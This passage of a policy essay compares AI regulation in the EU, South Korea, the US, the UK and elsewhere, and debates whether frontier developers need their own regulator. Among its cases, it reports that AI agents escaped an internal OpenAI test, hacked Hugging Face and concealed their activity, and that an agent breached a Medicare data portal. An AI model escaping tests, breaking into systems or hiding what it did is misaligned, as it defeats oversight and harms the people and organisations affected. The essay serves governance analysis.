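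Trade unions opposed the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The truck keeps no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act has requirements for such cases, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent yet. Standards cannot fill the gap, because they explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

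Ståhl and Romani call the period until August 2028 a "limbo", which overstates the immediate loss. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products do not apply before that date either, so forklift drivers have not lost any existing protection. The danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. Unions have reason to worry about the deadline, given how late the AI Act's own standards are.

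Some critics think the Omnibus changed too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". This is largely right for the listed uses, since a bank with a loan scorer faces much the same duties as before, 16 months later. But the machinery transfer does change the law's design and moves the EU towards the sectoral approach that the Commission rejected in 2021.

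### South Korea's first year

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026, so its main duties already apply. Besides the duties for high-impact AI, companies must tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. Large foreign companies that meet certain thresholds must appoint a representative in South Korea.

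The Act also tries to avoid double regulation by treating a company as having met its duties for high-impact AI where it has already taken equivalent measures under another law that the government recognises for this purpose. A maker of medical AI, for example, may not need to do the same work twice. The EU now allows something similar, but only where the Commission adopts a specific exemption.

Penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Many companies needed the time. When Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the Act took effect, only 2% had a plan for complying.

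The government opened a support desk for companies with questions about the Act. By September 2026 it had received 461 online queries, or about two a day. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117, about a quarter, were about whether a system counted as high-impact. Transparency probably drew more queries because labelling affects anyone who offers generative AI, while far fewer companies work in the high-impact fields. The queries about classification suggest that at least some companies find the boundary of high-impact AI unclear.

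The query counts are weak evidence of whether the Act works. One company may have asked several questions, and companies that ignored the law would have asked none. A small number of queries could mean that the guidance is clear, or that few companies worry about a law with no fines yet. The counts also don't show whether companies changed their systems, or whether any job or loan applicant got a fairer decision. The results of inspections and complaints after the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, would be better evidence.

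South Korea has at least shown that a country can bring a horizontal law into force on time. It made this easier by keeping the duties fairly light and the penalties low.

### Laws that stalled or shrank

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left much of the detail, including what counted as high-impact, to later regulations. It died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends unfinished bills. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said the government would not bring it back in the same form. Canada still has no general AI law.

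Colorado got further, passing an AI Act in 2024 that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps duties to inform people but drops the general duty of care.

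Colorado was also a target in the fight over pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December with an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot override a state law, and Congress had not passed a general pre-emption law by early December 2026. States can therefore still write horizontal AI laws, but they risk a federal lawsuit.

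Australia considered both designs. In a 2024 paper on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, the government offered three options: adapting the rules in each field, passing a framework law to coordinate them, or passing an AI Act for the whole economy. In December 2025 it decided, in its National AI Plan, to rely mainly on existing laws. Then, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September, and the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". The magazine Information Age reported in November that the government was planning an AI crackdown, but Australia has not passed an AI Act. A duty on developers to report such incidents quickly would address the three-month delay, and Australia could put that duty in sectoral laws or in an AI Act.

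Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 is an attempt to combine the two designs. It would set common rules for high-risk AI but leave sector regulators to apply them in their own fields. The data protection authority would coordinate the regulators and cover activities that have no sector regulator. Both the European Commission and the UK Parliament's human rights committee were concerned about that gap. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it has not become law.

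## Do general-purpose models need a law and a regulator of their own?

Suppose the bank builds its loan scorer on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and fit into products in any sector. A hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes, and a council uses it to answer letters about housing. If training left a fault in the model, all three have it. Each answers to a different regulator, and usually none of them oversees the company that trained the model.

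### Why start with the developer?

A deployer can do little about such a fault beyond filtering the model's answers or switching to another supplier. It normally uses the model over the internet, without access to the training data or the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A financial supervisor can order the bank to stop using the model, but that doesn't help the hospital, and only the developer can retrain the model.

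Sector law can partly cover general-purpose models. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if many financial firms rely on it, which brings the company under direct supervision. But in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies a year after the scheme began. Even if an AI developer were designated, it would be supervised only for its services to financial firms.

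Other dangers arise while the developer is training the model, testing it or using it for its own research. A regulator whose powers begin only once deployers use the model will be too late to address these dangers when they arise.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential version of this argument. It described three difficulties with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users find ways around them. Dangerous abilities also spread quickly once someone copies, steals or publishes a model. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a supervisor with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing.

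*From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific the law should be about duties such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and adopting security measures. It favours starting with broad principles under close supervision, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but the regulator must understand the developers' work from the start.

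Concern about internal use has grown since then. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. No banking or medicines regulator oversees the use of AI to build new models.

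### The Hugging Face break-in

According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, hacked the AI model host Hugging Face and took steps to conceal their activity. No bank, hospital or other deployer was involved, so the case is a good test of whether existing regulators could have regulated the developer before the incident.

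California came closest with its frontier law, SB 53, which had applied since January. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or stop a test. Its reporting duty may not have applied either, because most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also lists some cases where a model deceives its developer, which might have covered this one.

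The EU's rules for general-purpose models were already in force, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August. The rules apply to models on the EU market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it has not released. US federal agencies had general laws on computer crime and consumer protection, which apply mainly after damage has been done. In the UK, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had to write to ministers on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements existed (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

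So no regulator appears to have had the power to inspect or halt the test in advance. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could use the law against the developer, but only four months after the attack. Three federal agencies published ten practices for handling rogue agents, but these were voluntary, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

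The break-in is good evidence for rules on internal testing and for fast reporting. It is weaker evidence for requiring a licence at release, because the harm came from a test, not a product launch. The agents were being evaluated, and most frontier proposals would make developers run evaluations more often. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests without also requiring secure places to run them could make this kind of accident more common. An inspector might also have missed the weakness, as OpenAI's own engineers did.

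### The chapter the EU added

Passing a horizontal AI law doesn't settle whether general-purpose models need a law and a regulator of their own. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter for these models during negotiations.

The chapter divides models into two levels. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model is in the higher level. The duty to inform is probably the most useful part for the bank, because its supplier can check that information before building a loan scorer.

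The higher level is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A machine doing a billion billion of them each second would take about 116 days to reach that total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't carry such risk. The Commission can also put models trained with less computation in this level. Developers at this level must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

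A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training ends, when it can't yet calculate the model's danger. But compute is a rough proxy for danger. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, and a developer can make a smaller model more capable by training it on a larger model's outputs. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so.

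A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Under the code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, for example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but it gives developers less legal protection than those standards because it brings no presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

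Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It acts through its AI Office, whereas national authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. In effect, the EU's horizontal law contains a second law for general-purpose models, with its own regulator and its own test for when it applies. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say much about how well they work.

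### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American states have written laws that apply only to frontier developers and are not part of a general AI law. The table compares these laws with the main proposals in Congress as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
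| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Regulator able to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Regulator's approval needed before release of an advanced model |
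| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm from models' unintended actions |

The state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. Illinois goes furthest and is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York is placing its new frontier AI oversight office inside a sectoral regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services.

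The three federal proposals would go beyond requiring disclosure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws, as the news site Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ most on what happens before a developer gets into trouble. The MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act would station officials at the developer's offices, which is closer to what was needed in the Hugging Face case, although most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

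### Britain approaches by way of its cyber law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Rough notes that the government has not introduced them. Narayan, the AI minister, argued in autumn 2026 that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing and the state does not forbid training. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that Britons use but that were trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

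MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the UK to do more. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps. Before release, the UK lacks agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, adequate controls on training and internal use, and a requirement for safety evidence. After release, it lacks compulsory incident reporting and the power to halt a deployment. The committee also found weak safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers.

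It recommends combining five approaches, since it thinks none is enough alone:

- targeted rules for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- an international convention on AI safety

Only the second is plainly a law for developers. Existing regulators could handle much of the first and third, so a frontier regime would add to sectoral regulation, not replace it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had started instead with people harmed by AI, and it too wanted duties along the whole supply chain.

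The business committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Developers let it test their models voluntarily and can stop doing so. Narayan told Parliament in October (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing the latest generation. But a regulator with a legal right of access would not have needed to negotiate.

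Ministers have meanwhile sought some powers through an AI amendment, tabled on 19 October, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier.

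Much of this will depend on the secondary legislation. On the broader reading, Britain would regulate frontier developers through the sectors that depend on them, much like the critical third parties scheme in finance. That would fit its general approach, but it would not help with a model that no essential service uses yet.

Burnham went further in principle on 30 November, when he called for human control, rapid incident reporting and independent experts who check developers' work, perhaps inside their laboratories. Six days later his business secretary rejected compulsory checks before release. The two positions are compatible if the checks are voluntary or international, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused them.

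### From an agency for algorithms to licences

The idea of a central AI regulator predates today's models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt compared complex algorithms to drugs. Both can harm many people in ways that are hard to predict or trace. Because of this risk, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Tutt proposed an agency that would classify algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, set standards, and require advance approval for the most dangerous. He preferred one agency to many because expertise is scarce and the same technical problems recur across industries.

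Licensing became a mainstream proposal in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that included an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

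The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug has a stated use and a measurable effect on a defined group of patients, so a trial can test it. A general-purpose model has too many uses for any trial to cover, and its developer may update it every few weeks. An agency could test for a few severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but that would be a narrower job than the FDA's.

### The case against

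Critics have several objections to a special regime. The first, which Altman's change of mind bears on, is that large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, so they may welcome a licence that keeps smaller rivals out. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. A House of Lords committee warned of such "regulatory capture" in 2024 and noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking favourable rules, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

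The record since then is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Companies hoping to profit from regulation would be unlikely to do that. The state laws that did pass also reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small rivals avoid those costs. Capture is still possible, but it would more likely weaken the rules for large developers than burden start-ups.

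Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), question whether the usual tools of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would work. Disclosure is of little use if nobody can verify it. A licence needs an agreed test of safety, which doesn't exist, and an auditor without standards can approve almost anything, especially if the developer is paying. They also warn that a single "super-regulator" could duplicate the work of agencies that already oversee AI in their fields, or contradict them. They see more promise in reporting harmful incidents and overseeing auditors.

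That is a serious objection to licensing, but a much weaker one to the rest of the case for frontier regulation. The Hugging Face break-in best supports the case for incident reporting, which would also give officials the evidence they need to write better tests. Scarce expertise is a problem for sector regulators too. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, a team that few sector regulators could assemble, so splitting the work among them would probably make the shortage worse.

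The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the focus on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They argue that the defences therefore belong downstream, in email filters and banks' fraud checks, and that attempts to restrict who can build powerful models would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Their argument is persuasive about misuse, and it supports the sectoral approach. It is less persuasive about an accident inside the developer's own systems, where nobody downstream can intervene until the agents have escaped.

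Open models raise a separate difficulty because a developer cannot monitor every user or recall the model once it has published the weights. A law that required either would in practice ban publication. That would be a loss, because a hospital with the weights can test a model thoroughly, adjust it and keep running it if the supplier disappears, which removes part of the reason for regulating the developer. But other people with the weights can remove the safeguards. Checks before publication make more sense than duties afterwards, though a British or European check would do little about weights that a Chinese developer has already put online.

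The last worry, and the one British ministers raise most often, is that regulation will limit access to new models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The difference suggests that regulation may delay or prevent some releases. But Britain has no frontier law, so some of its delays must come from other rules or from commercial choices, and the EU's extra four percentage points reflect all its digital laws together. A duty to report incidents seems much less likely to drive a developer away than a wait for approval.

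In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan offer a way around several of these problems. They would regulate the company that develops frontier models rather than each model. Whether a company is covered could depend on how much it spends on AI research instead of the compute used in one training run. A regulator would examine the company's security, its internal use of AI and how it decides what is safe, as a banking supervisor examines a whole bank rather than each loan.

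A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI's test in July whether or not the model was on sale. It would also spare universities and small firms, and the rules would not need rewriting whenever developers found a new way to train. But it would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger one. California and New York already combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the developer's heavier duties, but a small company with a cheap, dangerous model could fall below both.
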